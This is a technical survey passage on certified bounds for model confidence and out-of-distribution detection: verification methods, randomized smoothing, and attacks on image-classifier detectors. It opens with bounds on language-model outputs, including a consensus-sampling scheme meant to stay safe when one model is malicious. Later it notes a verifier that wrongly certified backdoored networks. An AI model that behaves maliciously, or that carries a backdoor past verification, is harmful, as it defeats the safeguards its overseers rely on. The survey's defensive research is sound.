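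VALID's certificate covers every possible prompt, whereas ProoD's covers a ball around one outlier, but a low bound also means something different in each case. ProoD's bound of 0.207 applies to all ten classes at once, so the classifier's confidence must be low. VALID bounds M(y|x), the probability of a whole response, which is tiny for a long response even when the model gives each token a high probability. Twenty tokens at 90% each give 12%, and 200 give less than one in a billion. A low M(y|x) therefore means that the system will rarely produce that text, but does not show whether the model is uncertain.

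Other methods bound the distribution of responses as a whole. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) combines a 70-billion-parameter model that may have memorised copyrighted books with a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on openly licensed text. It blends the two models' probabilities at every token, keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the small model within a limit for the whole response. This divergence is an average of the logarithm of the probability ratio, so limiting it gives only weak protection against rare events. If the small model reproduces some passage with probability $10^{-9}$, a divergence limit of 10, in natural logarithms, still allows the blended model to reproduce it with probability 52%. Capping the logarithm of the ratio at 10 for every response, as VALID does apart from its adjustment for length, would allow only 0.002%.

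*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) bounds the total probability of all unsafe responses without needing a list of them. Its algorithm uses several models and assumes that s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round, it draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that response, divided by the average over all the models. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains. The total risk of an unsafe response is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. For example, with three models and s = 2, if two of the models each have a risk of one in a million on a given prompt, ten rounds keep the total risk to at most one in 100,000, even if the third model is malicious. Unlike VALID's guide, these models all read the prompt. Kalai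 and colleagues note that some attacks work on many language models at once, which would also raise the risk of the models assumed to be safe.

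## Verifying low confidence in networks not trained for it

CCU, GOOD and ProoD all get their certificates by controlling how all or part of a network is trained. Most networks in use were trained normally, and their owners may be unable to retrain them. Verification starts from the finished weights and tries to prove that confidence stays low throughout a ball around an outlier. It leaves the classifier's output unchanged, unlike adding ProoD's discriminator to a finished classifier.

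### Why exact verification is intractable

Maximising the gap between two logits is easy within one affine region of a ReLU network, but each hidden unit that switches on or off inside the ball can double the number of regions. With 60 such units there may be $2^{60}$ regions, or about $10^{18}$. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete even for logits alone (recounted in Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023, *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*). No known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

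Verifying confidence is harder than verifying labels because the proof needs the probabilities that the softmax function produces. A proof about labels can leave out softmax because the largest logit always gives the largest probability, as *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

### Penalties between layers

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, replace the exact problem with several easier ones. Let $z_0$ be the input, $z_k = h_k(z_{k-1})$ the output of layer k, and $c(z_n)$ the quantity to bound, such as the probability of one class. The equations $z_k = h_k(z_{k-1})$ are constraints that tie neighbouring layers together. The method removes these constraints and attaches a penalty function $\lambda_k(z_k)$ to each layer instead. For the values that a real input produces, the penalties cancel:

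$$c(z_n) = \lambda_1(h_1(z_0)) + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\bigl[\lambda_{k+1}(h_{k+1}(z_k)) - \lambda_k(z_k)\bigr] + \bigl[c(z_n) - \lambda_n(z_n)\bigr]$$

Each term on the right depends on only one of the vectors $z_0, \dots, z_n$. The method maximises each term separately, letting each $z_k$ take any value within limits computed beforehand. The sum of these maxima is therefore an upper bound on $c(z_n)$ for any choice of penalty functions, though a poor choice makes the bound loose.

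The network with two hidden units from the discussion of IBP shows how the penalty can tighten the bound. Its hidden units apply ReLUs to $a_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $a_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, both between −0.2 and 0.2, and the logit difference is the sum of their outputs. The penalty is $\theta(a_1 + a_2)$, which equals $\theta(2x_1 - 1)$. With θ = 0, the bound is 0.4, the same as from IBP. With θ = 0.5, the input term is at most 0.1, and each hidden unit contributes the maximum of ReLU(a) − a/2, which is also 0.1. The bound is therefore 0.3, closer to the true maximum of 0.2.

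The bound would be exact if the penalty were the sum of the two ReLUs. The second problem would then have the value zero, but the first would be the original problem again. Berrada and colleagues prove that penalties giving an exact bound exist whenever the quantity to bound is an average over the network's outputs. In practice they choose simple penalties and adjust the coefficients by gradient descent. They can solve the separate problems approximately during the descent, but the final bound requires their exact maxima or upper bounds on them.

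### Averages instead of worst cases

Berrada and colleagues call their framework the functional Lagrangian. For ordinary networks, using linear penalties in this framework reproduces an earlier verification method. The framework also handles random layers and random inputs. In those cases the equation above holds on average, and the maximum is still an upper bound because an average cannot exceed it.

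Their small example has a random input $X_0$ between −1 and 1, with mean 0 and variance 1. The next layer outputs a random number $X_1$ between 0 and 1 whose mean is $X_0^2$, and the task is to bound the average of $e^{-X_1}$. The range of $X_1$ alone gives a bound of 1, the value at $X_1 = 0$. A linear penalty $\theta X_1$ gives

$$\max_{0 \le x \le 1}\bigl(e^{-x} - \theta x\bigr) + \theta\,\mathbb{E}[X_0^2]$$

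The average of $X_0^2$ is 1. For θ = −0.632 the maximum is 1, reached at both ends of the interval, so the bound falls to 1 − 0.632, or about 0.37. (Berrada and colleagues define $X_1$ as a normal variable cut off at 0 and 1. The cut-off would lower its mean and raise the true average to 0.61, so their result requires a mean of $X_0^2$ after the cut-off.)

A Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a probability distribution, and a Monte Carlo dropout network switches off randomly chosen units each time it runs. Both average their softmax probabilities over the random draws, so disagreement between draws lowers confidence. Raina and Schmah (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* that Bayesian detection scores outperformed the corresponding deterministic ones on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with at most 5,000 training images.

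Verification must show that the expected softmax probability of every class stays below a threshold at every point of the ball. Suppose half of the draws give 90% for dog and 5% for cat, and the other half give the reverse. The network's confidence is 47.5%, but a method that considers the worst possible draw cannot prove a bound below 90%.

With linear penalties, the problems for the intermediate layers split into one small problem per unit, each with a closed-form solution. The last problem, maximising a softmax probability minus a linear penalty on the logits, is harder. Berrada and colleagues solve it exactly by trying every combination in which each logit is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. Ten classes give $3^{10}$, or 59,049, combinations, which a cluster of processors can check in milliseconds, but a hundred classes would give about $5 \times 10^{47}$. *Vertex-Softmax*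 (2026) needs only K + 1 candidates to maximise a weighted sum of K softmax outputs over a box. However, its problem has no penalty term, and adding one can move the maximum away from the corners of the box.

### Results for Bayesian and dropout networks

Berrada and colleagues tested networks that had not been trained for verification. Their baseline was bound propagation, which carries limits on the activations and the random weights through the layers. They used EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, as the outliers for MNIST, and CIFAR-100 as the outliers for CIFAR-10.

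| Network | l-infinity radius | GAUC, bound propagation | GAUC, functional Lagrangian | AAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, MNIST | 0.01 | 55.4% | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| Bayesian, MNIST | 0.05 | 18.9% | 36.1% | 88.8% |
| Dropout, MNIST | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| Dropout, MNIST | 0.05 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the guarantee improves from a vacuous 0% to a still weak 29%. The worst-case AUC lies between 29.5% and 67.4%, so the proof does not establish that the detector beats chance. The radius is only about a quarter of the step between neighbouring pixel levels, so the ball around a stored photograph contains no other image that can be stored at those levels. Networks trained with IBP have stronger certificates at ten times this radius.

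The Bayesian network's AAUC rises with the radius. A perfect attack could not produce this result, because the larger ball contains the smaller one, so the attack at 0.05 must have missed inputs on which the network has high confidence.

For the CIFAR-10 network, bound propagation took a median of 372 seconds per image. The new step, the functional Lagrangian, used the limits this produced and added only 49 seconds.

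### From single images to families of noise

The same framework can bound average confidence when random noise, such as sensor noise, disturbs an outlier. The exact noise distribution is usually unknown, so the bound must hold for a family of distributions. A ball certificate is the special case in which each distribution puts all its probability on one altered image.

In the experiment, the noise in each pixel is independent and lies between −0.04 and 0.04. It must also be sub-Gaussian with parameter σ = 0.1, which means that for every number s

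$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{s\omega}\bigr] \le e^{s^2\sigma^2/2}$$

where ω is the noise in one pixel. This condition forces the mean to be zero. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result, all zero-mean noise within ±0.04 already satisfies it with σ = 0.04. The family therefore contains all independent zero-mean noise in that range, and the smaller σ would have described it equally well and might have given a tighter bound.

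Independence helps because the noise in different pixels partly cancels. If a unit sums the 784 pixels of an MNIST image with weight 0.1 each, the worst noise shifts its input by 3.14, but the standard deviation of the shift is at most 0.11. Linear penalties use only the mean of the noise, so Berrada and colleagues add an exponential term to the first penalty. The sub-Gaussian condition bounds the average of this term.

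They applied this to a small convolutional MNIST network trained with Hein and colleagues' method to have low confidence on noise images. The guaranteed AUC was 5.4% with bound propagation, 5.6% with linear penalties and 23.2% with the exponential term. The 5.4% holds for every altered image in the ball, while the 23.2% is a weaker guarantee about confidence averaged over the noise. If the average probability of a class is 30%, up to a third of the noisy images could still get 90%. The weaker guarantee also does not protect against an attacker who chooses the altered image.

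### Bounded ranges and intermediate limits

The proof requires the input and every layer's output to stay within finite limits with probability 1. Gaussian weights are unbounded, so Berrada and colleagues truncate each weight's distribution at three standard deviations. Their Bayesian MNIST network has two hidden layers of 128 units and about 118,000 weights. In a draw from the original distribution, about 320 of those weights would fall beyond the cut-off, so the certificate covers only the truncated network.

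The result also depends heavily on the limits computed for the intermediate layers. In a separate test of label stability on a Bayesian MNIST network with one hidden layer of 512 units, the functional Lagrangian certified 57.0% of images using limits from IBP and 74.6% using limits from a tighter method.

### Confidence proofs with current verifiers

Newer verifiers mostly accept linear conditions on a network's output. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) describes the input to one of them, α,β-CROWN, as a function, a set of inputs, linear constraints on the outputs and a time limit. The verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". Confidence is not linear in the logits, but limits on the logit differences are linear constraints. GOOD's formula turns these limits into a bound on confidence. Confidence can be low even when some differences are large. For example, it is 11.1% when nine logits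 are equal and a tenth is lower by 5.

*TorchLean* (2026) checks bounds on logits in the proof assistant Lean and uses them to prove that a label stays the same. These bounds would also give a bound on confidence. Such checking is useful because verifiers can be wrong. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), two algorithms in α,β-CROWN ignore rounding errors, and one of them wrongly reported 97% robust accuracy for networks with planted backdoors.

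Other work handles the softmax directly. Wei and colleagues bounded the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, for an ensemble of five CIFAR-10 networks. At radius 2/256 around test images, their best bound on the average worst-case score was 0.917, compared with 0.690 for unaltered images. A uniform prediction scores 0.9, so even at this small radius the bound does not rule out predictions worse than uniform.

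Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, extended the verifier Marabou to check whether a network gives any two sufficiently close inputs the same label when its confidence on one of them exceeds a threshold. A successful check proves that confidence is low near every boundary between classes, but the network can still be highly confident on an outlier far from all boundaries.

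Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) address the OOD problem more directly in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* by working backwards from the network's output. Their algorithm, INVPROP, now part of α,β-CROWN, computes a region containing every input that the network judges in-distribution. Any input in the permitted domain but outside this region is therefore guaranteed to be classified as an outlier, without verifying a separate ball around each one.

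Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a network with two classes and an extra outlier class, trained on two clusters of points in a plane. Using 40 straight lines, INVPROP took 3.8 seconds to find an enclosure 4.39 times as large as the true region. Splitting the plane into quadrants reduced the ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds. Without splitting, a slower solver took 26 minutes to reach 1.47. They call the experiment a proof of concept and warn that their splitting strategy might not scale to higher dimensions.

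### Label certificates as outlier detectors

Label verification is more mature, so stable labels might offer a way to identify in-distribution inputs. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues tested this in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024), using GPUPoly, a verifier based on convex approximations. They varied the radius and counted how many in-distribution and out-of-distribution images kept a provably stable label.

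The certificates worked well for detecting errors on in-distribution images. Requiring a modest certified radius removed about 75% of misclassified images but only about 11% of correctly classified ones.

The certificates were less successful at detecting outliers. On a traffic-sign network trained with outlier exposure, softmax confidence separated signs from CIFAR-10 images with an AUC of 97.9%, while the certificates reached only 18.9%. With CIFAR-100 and SVHN as outliers, the certificates reached 20.1% and 34.2%. An AUC below 50% means that outliers tended to have stable labels over larger balls than traffic signs did. The certificates did better on a normally trained convolutional MNIST network with Japanese characters as outliers. Their AUC there was 87.1%, compared with 85.5% for softmax confidence and 92.0% for a method based on Mahalanobis distance.

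Franco and colleagues suggest that outlier exposure makes the network's output more stable around outliers. A stable output can still have low confidence. For example, if one of the 43 traffic-sign logits is 0.02 and the others are 0 throughout a ball, the label never changes and the confidence is only 2.4%. The poor AUCs are therefore evidence against using label certificates to detect outliers, but not against certificates of low confidence.

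Franco and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network's label becomes stable far enough along almost every ray, provided that the ball stays within one affine region. This happens for the same reason that confidence grows. For example, if the top logit leads by 0.2α − 1 and changing every pixel by r can reduce that lead by at most 4r, the label is stable up to radius 2.25 at α = 50 and 24.75 at α = 500. They note that valid images cannot move this far.

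How much a detection score changes under perturbation can be more informative than whether the label changes. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) is based on the observation that small perturbations change the scores of in-distribution images less than those of outliers. Its detector searches around each input for the lowest score and uses that as the input's score, which widens the gap between the two groups but does not provide a certified guarantee.

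## Certificates from random sampling

Randomized smoothing needs only a network's outputs, whereas interval bounds and verifiers need its weights and give looser bounds as networks grow. It adds random noise to an input many times and averages the network's outputs. This average provably cannot change quickly as the input moves, whatever the network computes. The guarantee applies to the average, not to the network's own output, and in practice it holds only with high probability.

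### Why an average changes slowly

Let $F_k(x)$ be the probability that the network gives to class k. Smoothing replaces it with

$$G_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F_k(x+\varepsilon)\bigr], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)$$

where s is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. If $G_k(x) = p$, then at every x' within l2 distance r

$$G_k(x') \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{s}\right)$$

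Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The right-hand side grows with p, so setting p to the largest smoothed probability gives a bound that holds for every class.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove the bound in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* by finding the network whose average rises fastest as the input moves. If p is 0.1, this worst case is a network that outputs 1 on the tenth of the noise cloud furthest in one direction and 0 on the rest. The region where it outputs 1 begins 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. If the input moves half a standard deviation towards that region, the region begins 0.78 standard deviations away and contains 21.7% of the cloud. The bound for p = 0.1 and r = 0.5s is therefore 0.217.

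Salman and colleagues also prove a simpler Lipschitz bound, $p + \sqrt{2/\pi}\,r/s$, which gives 0.499 in the same case. For outputs between 0 and 1, the constant $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ can be halved, because the slope of Φ never exceeds $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. This lowers the bound to 0.299, still well above 0.217.

Both bounds use the l2 norm. The table shows the first bound when the smoothed confidence is at its minimum of 10% and the l2 radius is 0.554. An l2 ball of this radius contains the l-infinity ball of radius 0.01 for CIFAR-10 images.

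| Noise s | r/s | Bound on smoothed confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 4.62 | 99.96% |
| 0.25 | 2.22 | 82.5% |
| 0.50 | 1.11 | 43.1% |
| 1.00 | 0.55 | 23.4% |

A low bound requires noise about as large as the whole range of pixel values, which leaves little of the image visible.

### The smoothed model and its samples

*Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, stresses that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still be very confident at single points. Suppose it has 99% confidence in a region where 1% of the noisy samples land, and 10% confidence elsewhere. The smoothed confidence is at most 10.9%, but an attacker with access to the original network can search for the 99% region. To benefit from the certificate, an operator has to run the smoothed model, which takes many passes for each input.

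Nobody can compute the average exactly for a deep network, so the certificate estimates it from n random samples and adds a safety margin. With probability at least 1 − α, the true average exceeds the sample average by at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2n}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. The table shows the effect of this margin for one class with a sample average of 0.1, r = 0.5s and α = 0.001.

| Samples | Margin | Certified bound |
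|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.372 | 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.059 | 30.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 24.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 22.7% |

The failure probability applies to each certificate separately, so among 1,000 outliers, one such bound could be wrong on average. The calculation also assumes independent Gaussian noise. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) examines attacks on smoothing through the random number generator.

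### Using the whole distribution of scores

An average of 10% can come from a network that outputs 10% every time or from one that outputs 100% a tenth of the time. The bound above has to allow for the second. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain tighter bounds by also using how the scores vary. With a single threshold c, their upper bound is

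$$G(x') \;\le\; c + (1-c)\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + \frac{r}{s}\right)$$

where q is the probability that the noisy score at x is at least c. Scores below the threshold contribute at most c, the others contribute at most 1, and the share of high scores obeys the same smoothing bound as before. Their full theorem adds up such steps over many thresholds.

This could matter a great deal for outliers. With s = 0.25 and r = 0.554, the bound based on the average is at least 82.5%. Suppose the score is the largest class probability in each noisy copy, which covers all classes at once, and it stays below 12% in all 100,000 samples. Kumar and colleagues use a margin that is valid for all thresholds together, 0.0062 at α = 0.001, which gives a bound of 46.1%. A binomial limit for one threshold chosen in advance is much smaller, about 0.00007, and gives 16.9%. That is lower than GOOD-80's 22.7% for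 the chimpanzee, although it concerns a different model and a hypothetical outlier. To achieve this, the network would have to give low confidence on every noisy copy of the outlier and still correctly classify equally noisy copies of normal images.

Kumar and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on a network's confidence but test only the lower ones, which certify that confidence in the predicted class stays high around CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images. They were concerned that label certificates ignore confidence, since a noisy copy of an image that the network labels "dog" with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 99%. They found very little correlation between an image's certified label radius and the network's confidence on that image.

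### DISTRO

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* applies smoothing to outliers and introduces a system named DISTRO. In DISTRO, a diffusion model removes the noise from a noisy copy of the input in a single step, and an ordinary classifier processes the cleaned image. ProoD's certified discriminator estimates p(in|x) from the original input, and the usual mixing formula combines this estimate with the classifier's output.

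DISTRO includes a denoiser because ordinary networks classify noisy images poorly. At s = 0.12, smoothing certified the correct label for only 28.1% of CIFAR-10 test images with a normally trained network. A denoiser in front of a classifier trained with outlier exposure raised this to 82.3%, and the full DISTRO system reached 82.8%, so nearly all of the gain comes from the denoiser.

The table compares DISTRO with ProoD on CIFAR-10. The detection scores are averages over eight kinds of outlier.

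| Measure | ProoD | DISTRO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Certified label accuracy, s = 0.12 | 33.9% | 82.8% |
| AUC | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| AAUC, l-infinity radius 0.01 | 64.2% | 83.2% |
| GAUC, l-infinity radius 0.01 | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| Reported "l2 GAUC", s = 0.12 | 52.4% | 89.0% |

The l-infinity guarantee barely changes because it depends only on ProoD's discriminator. The higher AAUC shows that DISTRO resisted the attacks better, but part of this gain may come from weaker attacks, since the DISTRO paper notes that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective.

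The l2 evaluation used 10,000 noisy copies of each input and a failure probability of 0.001. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images alone, that means 100 million passes through the denoiser and the classifier.

### A theorem that starts at one half

The 89.0% figure depends on DISTRO's Theorem 3.1, which uses a condition from label certificates. If the top class has a smoothed probability p above one half, its probability stays above one half at every distance below $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so it remains the prediction. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes the standard procedure, which uses one batch of samples to pick the leading class and a second to find a lower limit on p. If that limit does not exceed one half, the procedure returns no certificate.

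Theorem 3.1 states that if the smoothed confidence p is above one half, then

$$\max_k G_k(x') \;\le\; p + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\Phi^{-1}(p) \qquad \text{whenever } \|x'-x\|_2 < s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

This is the Lipschitz bound evaluated at the label radius. It is correct, but it cannot certify low confidence because p, and therefore the bound, always exceeds one half. The bound exceeds 1 once p passes about 0.66, and the radius shrinks to zero as p approaches one half. At p = 0.6 and s = 0.12, the theorem limits confidence to 80.2% within a radius of 0.03. An outlier that the classifier handles well, with a smoothed confidence of 15%, gets no certificate.

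The paper explains the gap by saying that Lipschitz continuity fails for inputs with p at or below one half, but neither its own proof of the Lipschitz constant nor Salman and colleagues' proof of the tighter bound assumes that p is above one half. For the outlier at 15%, with s = 0.12, the tighter bound certifies a confidence of at most 29.6% within a radius of 0.06. The radius can be any fixed number and need not depend on p.

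The missing bound affects the reported scores. The l2 evaluation gives every input with p at or below one half a score of 0, which is below the 10% minimum. Unlike GAUC, it also raises the scores of in-distribution inputs to their upper bounds. For example, an outlier with a smoothed confidence of 0.45 and a normal image with 0.55 receive scores of 0 and 0.65, so the evaluation counts the pair as correctly ranked. But within a distance of s/2, the outlier's confidence could reach 0.646, above the normal image's 0.55.

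The "l2 GAUC" is therefore not a lower limit on the worst-case AUC. ATOM, which trains on attacked outliers and provides no certificate, scores 97.2% on it despite a certified label accuracy of 0%. A second comparison, which uses the same architecture for every method, lists an l-infinity GAUC of 97.6% for ATOM beside an AAUC of 62.8%. GAUC cannot exceed AAUC, so that entry must be wrong. A valid l2 version would keep the normal images' smoothed confidences, fix one radius and give each outlier the bound that uses Φ, and it could use the same noisy samples.

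### Certifying the verdict

The one-half condition is not a problem when the smoothed quantity is a binary decision. In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020) certify a detector's decision that an input is in-distribution or out-of-distribution. If the detector handles an outlier well, it labels most of the outlier's noisy copies out-of-distribution, so that label's share is above one half and the usual radius applies.

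Kopetzki and colleagues use detectors built on Dirichlet-based models, which output K positive numbers that act like counts of evidence for each of K classes. For three classes, the counts (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both give probabilities of one third, but the model has little evidence in the first case and strong evidence for a three-way tie in the second. The detectors use the differential entropy of the resulting Dirichlet distribution, a measure of its spread, as an uncertainty score and label an input an outlier if the score exceeds a threshold. The certificate covers this outlier decision but does not bound the class probabilities.

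For CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the outliers, the results at s = 0.5 show how little a certificate on one side can mean.

| Model | CIFAR-10 images certified in-distribution | SVHN images certified OOD |
|---|---|---|
| PriorNet | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| PostNet | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| PostNet, trained with noise | 65.3% | 73.2% |
| EvNet, trained with noise | 63.9% | 85.6% |

The smoothed PostNet classifies every image as an outlier. All these classifications are certified, but they are correct for the house numbers, where the average radius is 1.37, and wrong for the normal CIFAR-10 images. Training with noise gave more balanced results in most cases, but no setting did equally well on both sets of images.

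### Bounding a median

Many detectors use scores without a fixed range, such as sums of exponentiated logits, and a single extreme sample can dominate their average. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, smooth with the median instead. At every point within distance r of x, the median noisy score lies between two percentiles of the noisy scores at x:

$$\Phi(-r/s) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(r/s)$$

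For r = 0.5s, these are the 30.9th and 69.1st percentiles. To see why, let c be the 69.1st percentile at x. A noisy score is either at most c or not, so the smoothing bound applies to the probability that it is. This probability is 69.1% at x and cannot fall below Φ(0.5 − 0.5), or 50%, within the ball. The median noisy score therefore stays at or below c.

With finitely many samples, Chiang and colleagues sort the scores and use the binomial distribution to choose one that is very likely to lie beyond the required percentile. They applied this to object detectors, with 2,000 samples per image and s = 0.25. Smoothing lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 48.7% to 31.9%, and the certified value at l2 radius 0.36 was 4.2%. Their attack lowered recall by only 1.1%, which suggests the bound is loose.

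Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, apply median smoothing to outlier detection. Their method, ROSS, computes an existing detection score on 25 noisy copies, where a high score means in-distribution. Let m be the median of these scores and d the median distance of the scores from m. The final score is

$$\min(c, m) + \max(0,\, m-c)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{d}\right)$$

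The threshold c is the 5th percentile of m on held-out normal images, and λ is 0.05. Below the threshold, the score is the median. Above it, inputs with stable scores get a bonus, since outliers' scores tend to be less stable. With c = 0.6 and m = 0.8, a spread of 0.01 gives a score of 1.8, and a spread of 0.1 gives 0.9.

Stoica and colleagues test ROSS with attacks but do not certify it. Under an attack on outliers at l-infinity radius 8/255, the AUC on CIFAR-10 was 3.8% for ordinary confidence and 52.7% when ROSS processed the same score. On CIFAR-100 it was 5.7% and 37.5%, so even with ROSS the attacked outliers usually scored higher than normal images. Their CIFAR-10 results with another base score, GEN, show that the choice of noise involves a tradeoff between ordinary detection and resistance to attack.

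| Noise s | AUC without attack | AUC after attack, radius 2/255 | AUC after attack, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 77.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 79.3% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 78.8% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 50.5% |

These attacks target the base score rather than ROSS itself. An attack on ROSS, with five noisy copies and radius 4/255, was weaker and left the AUC about 3 points higher. A better attack could still lower all these figures.

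Chiang and colleagues' theorem could bound the median part of ROSS, but not with 25 samples at these radii. An l-infinity radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an l2 radius of 0.435, or 4.35 standard deviations at s = 0.1. At that radius, the bound would require the 99.9993rd percentile of the scores, and it takes about a million samples to find an upper limit for that percentile with 99.9% confidence. Twenty-five samples support an l2 radius of only 0.07. Processing them in parallel is fast, however, and raised the time per image from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

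### What the noise does to other tasks

A denoiser reduces the damage from noise but does not eliminate it. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025) measured the damage in *Beyond Classification* on four tasks with DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network. They added noise to clean images, removed it with one step of a diffusion model, and fed the result to the network. Under the linear noise schedule common in such models, their low and high noise settings correspond to s of about 0.02 and 1.0. The table gives results for the smallest version of the network.

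| Task | Clean images | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 94.9% | 95.5% | 80.6% |
| Segmentation overlap | 79.3% | 79.0% | 61.3% |
| Image retrieval precision | 84.5% | 83.8% | 62.0% |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Larger networks did not avoid the loss. For the largest version, the depth error rose by 57%, from 0.42 to 0.66. In one example, the high setting erased a boat, the main object in the photograph, and the segmentation map was empty.

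The high noise setting resisted every attack that Belousov and colleagues tried. It is also roughly where the bound based on the average became useful for l-infinity balls on CIFAR-10. The low noise setting preserved performance but gave poor protection. At l-infinity radius 3/255, an attack that didn't take the denoiser into account cut classification accuracy to 2.2%.

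## Attacks inside and outside certified regions

Most outlier detectors have no certificate, so the only evidence about their behaviour in a ball comes from attacks. An attack can prove that a detector fails, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier on the altered input, but it can't prove that the detector is safe. More steps and starting points only make the attack less likely to miss a failure. When one detector has a certificate for a region, attacks also show how other detectors behave there and how loose the certificate might be.

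### The balls that CCU certifies

Meinke and Hein attacked ten detectors, including CCU, in the largest balls that CCU could certify around 200 images of uniform noise. CCU's confidence there is at most 1.1 times that of a uniform prediction, or 11% for CIFAR-10. The attack took 500 steps from each of 50 random starting points, then corrected the result to be a valid image inside the ball.

The success rate is the share of balls in which the attack found an image that scored as more in-distribution than the median test image. The AUC measures how well the detector separates the attacked noise from the test images.

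| Detector | CIFAR-10: success rate | CIFAR-10: AUC | CIFAR-100: success rate | CIFAR-100: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.5% | 23.9% | 100.0% | 17.3% |
| Evidential deep learning | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Training on generated outliers | 100.0% | 25.3% | 89.5% | 15.3% |
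| ODIN (rescaled logits, adjusted input) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2.5% |
| ACET | 0.0% | 99.9% | 3.5% | 95.8% |
| CCU | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Without an attack, outlier exposure separated uniform noise from test images almost perfectly, with AUCs of 98.8% on CIFAR-10 and 99.1% on CIFAR-100. But every ball contained an image on which the model was more confident than on the median test photograph.

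ACET, which trains on attacked outliers, nearly matched CCU when its training outliers were photographs from Tiny Images. Meinke and Hein also trained a version on attacked noise. Although the test also used noise, the attack succeeded against this version in 64.5% of the balls on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on CIFAR-100. They attribute this to the shape of the balls, since this version had trained on l-infinity balls of radius 0.3, which overlap little with the large ellipsoids that CCU's metric produces.

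The choice of balls favours CCU because its certificate determined their shape and size. The other detectors' failures are still real, since none of the balls contains a training or test image that would warrant high confidence.

On CIFAR-10, CCU has an AUC of 100% under attack and a certified AUC of 94.71%. Its lowest confidence on any CIFAR-10 test image was 10.01%, so the 100% means that the attack found no point in any ball with confidence above that level. The certified upper bound on confidence in the balls is 11%, and the 529 test images with confidence between 10.01% and 11% account for the whole difference between the two AUCs.

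CCU's certified AUC exceeds every other detector's attacked AUC on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10, although Meinke and Hein write that it does on both. On CIFAR-100, CCU's worst-case AUC is at least 98.70% and ACET's is at most 95.8%, so CCU is provably better than ACET in these balls. On CIFAR-10, ACET's attacked AUC of 99.9% is above CCU's certified 94.71%, so it is unknown which detector has the higher worst-case AUC. A better attack might lower ACET's figure a great deal, but it could not push CCU's below 94.71%.

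### Small changes to photographs

Photographs of objects outside the training classes are a harder test than noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers in l-infinity balls of radius 0.01. The table gives the AUC before and after the attack for three kinds of outlier.

| Classifier | CIFAR-100 photographs | House numbers (SVHN) | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 84.3% → 13.0% | 87.7% → 10.6% | 90.8% → 56.4% |
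| Outlier exposure | 92.4% → 11.0% | 97.6% → 3.7% | 98.7% → 75.7% |
| CCU | 93.0% → 23.3% | 97.1% → 14.8% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
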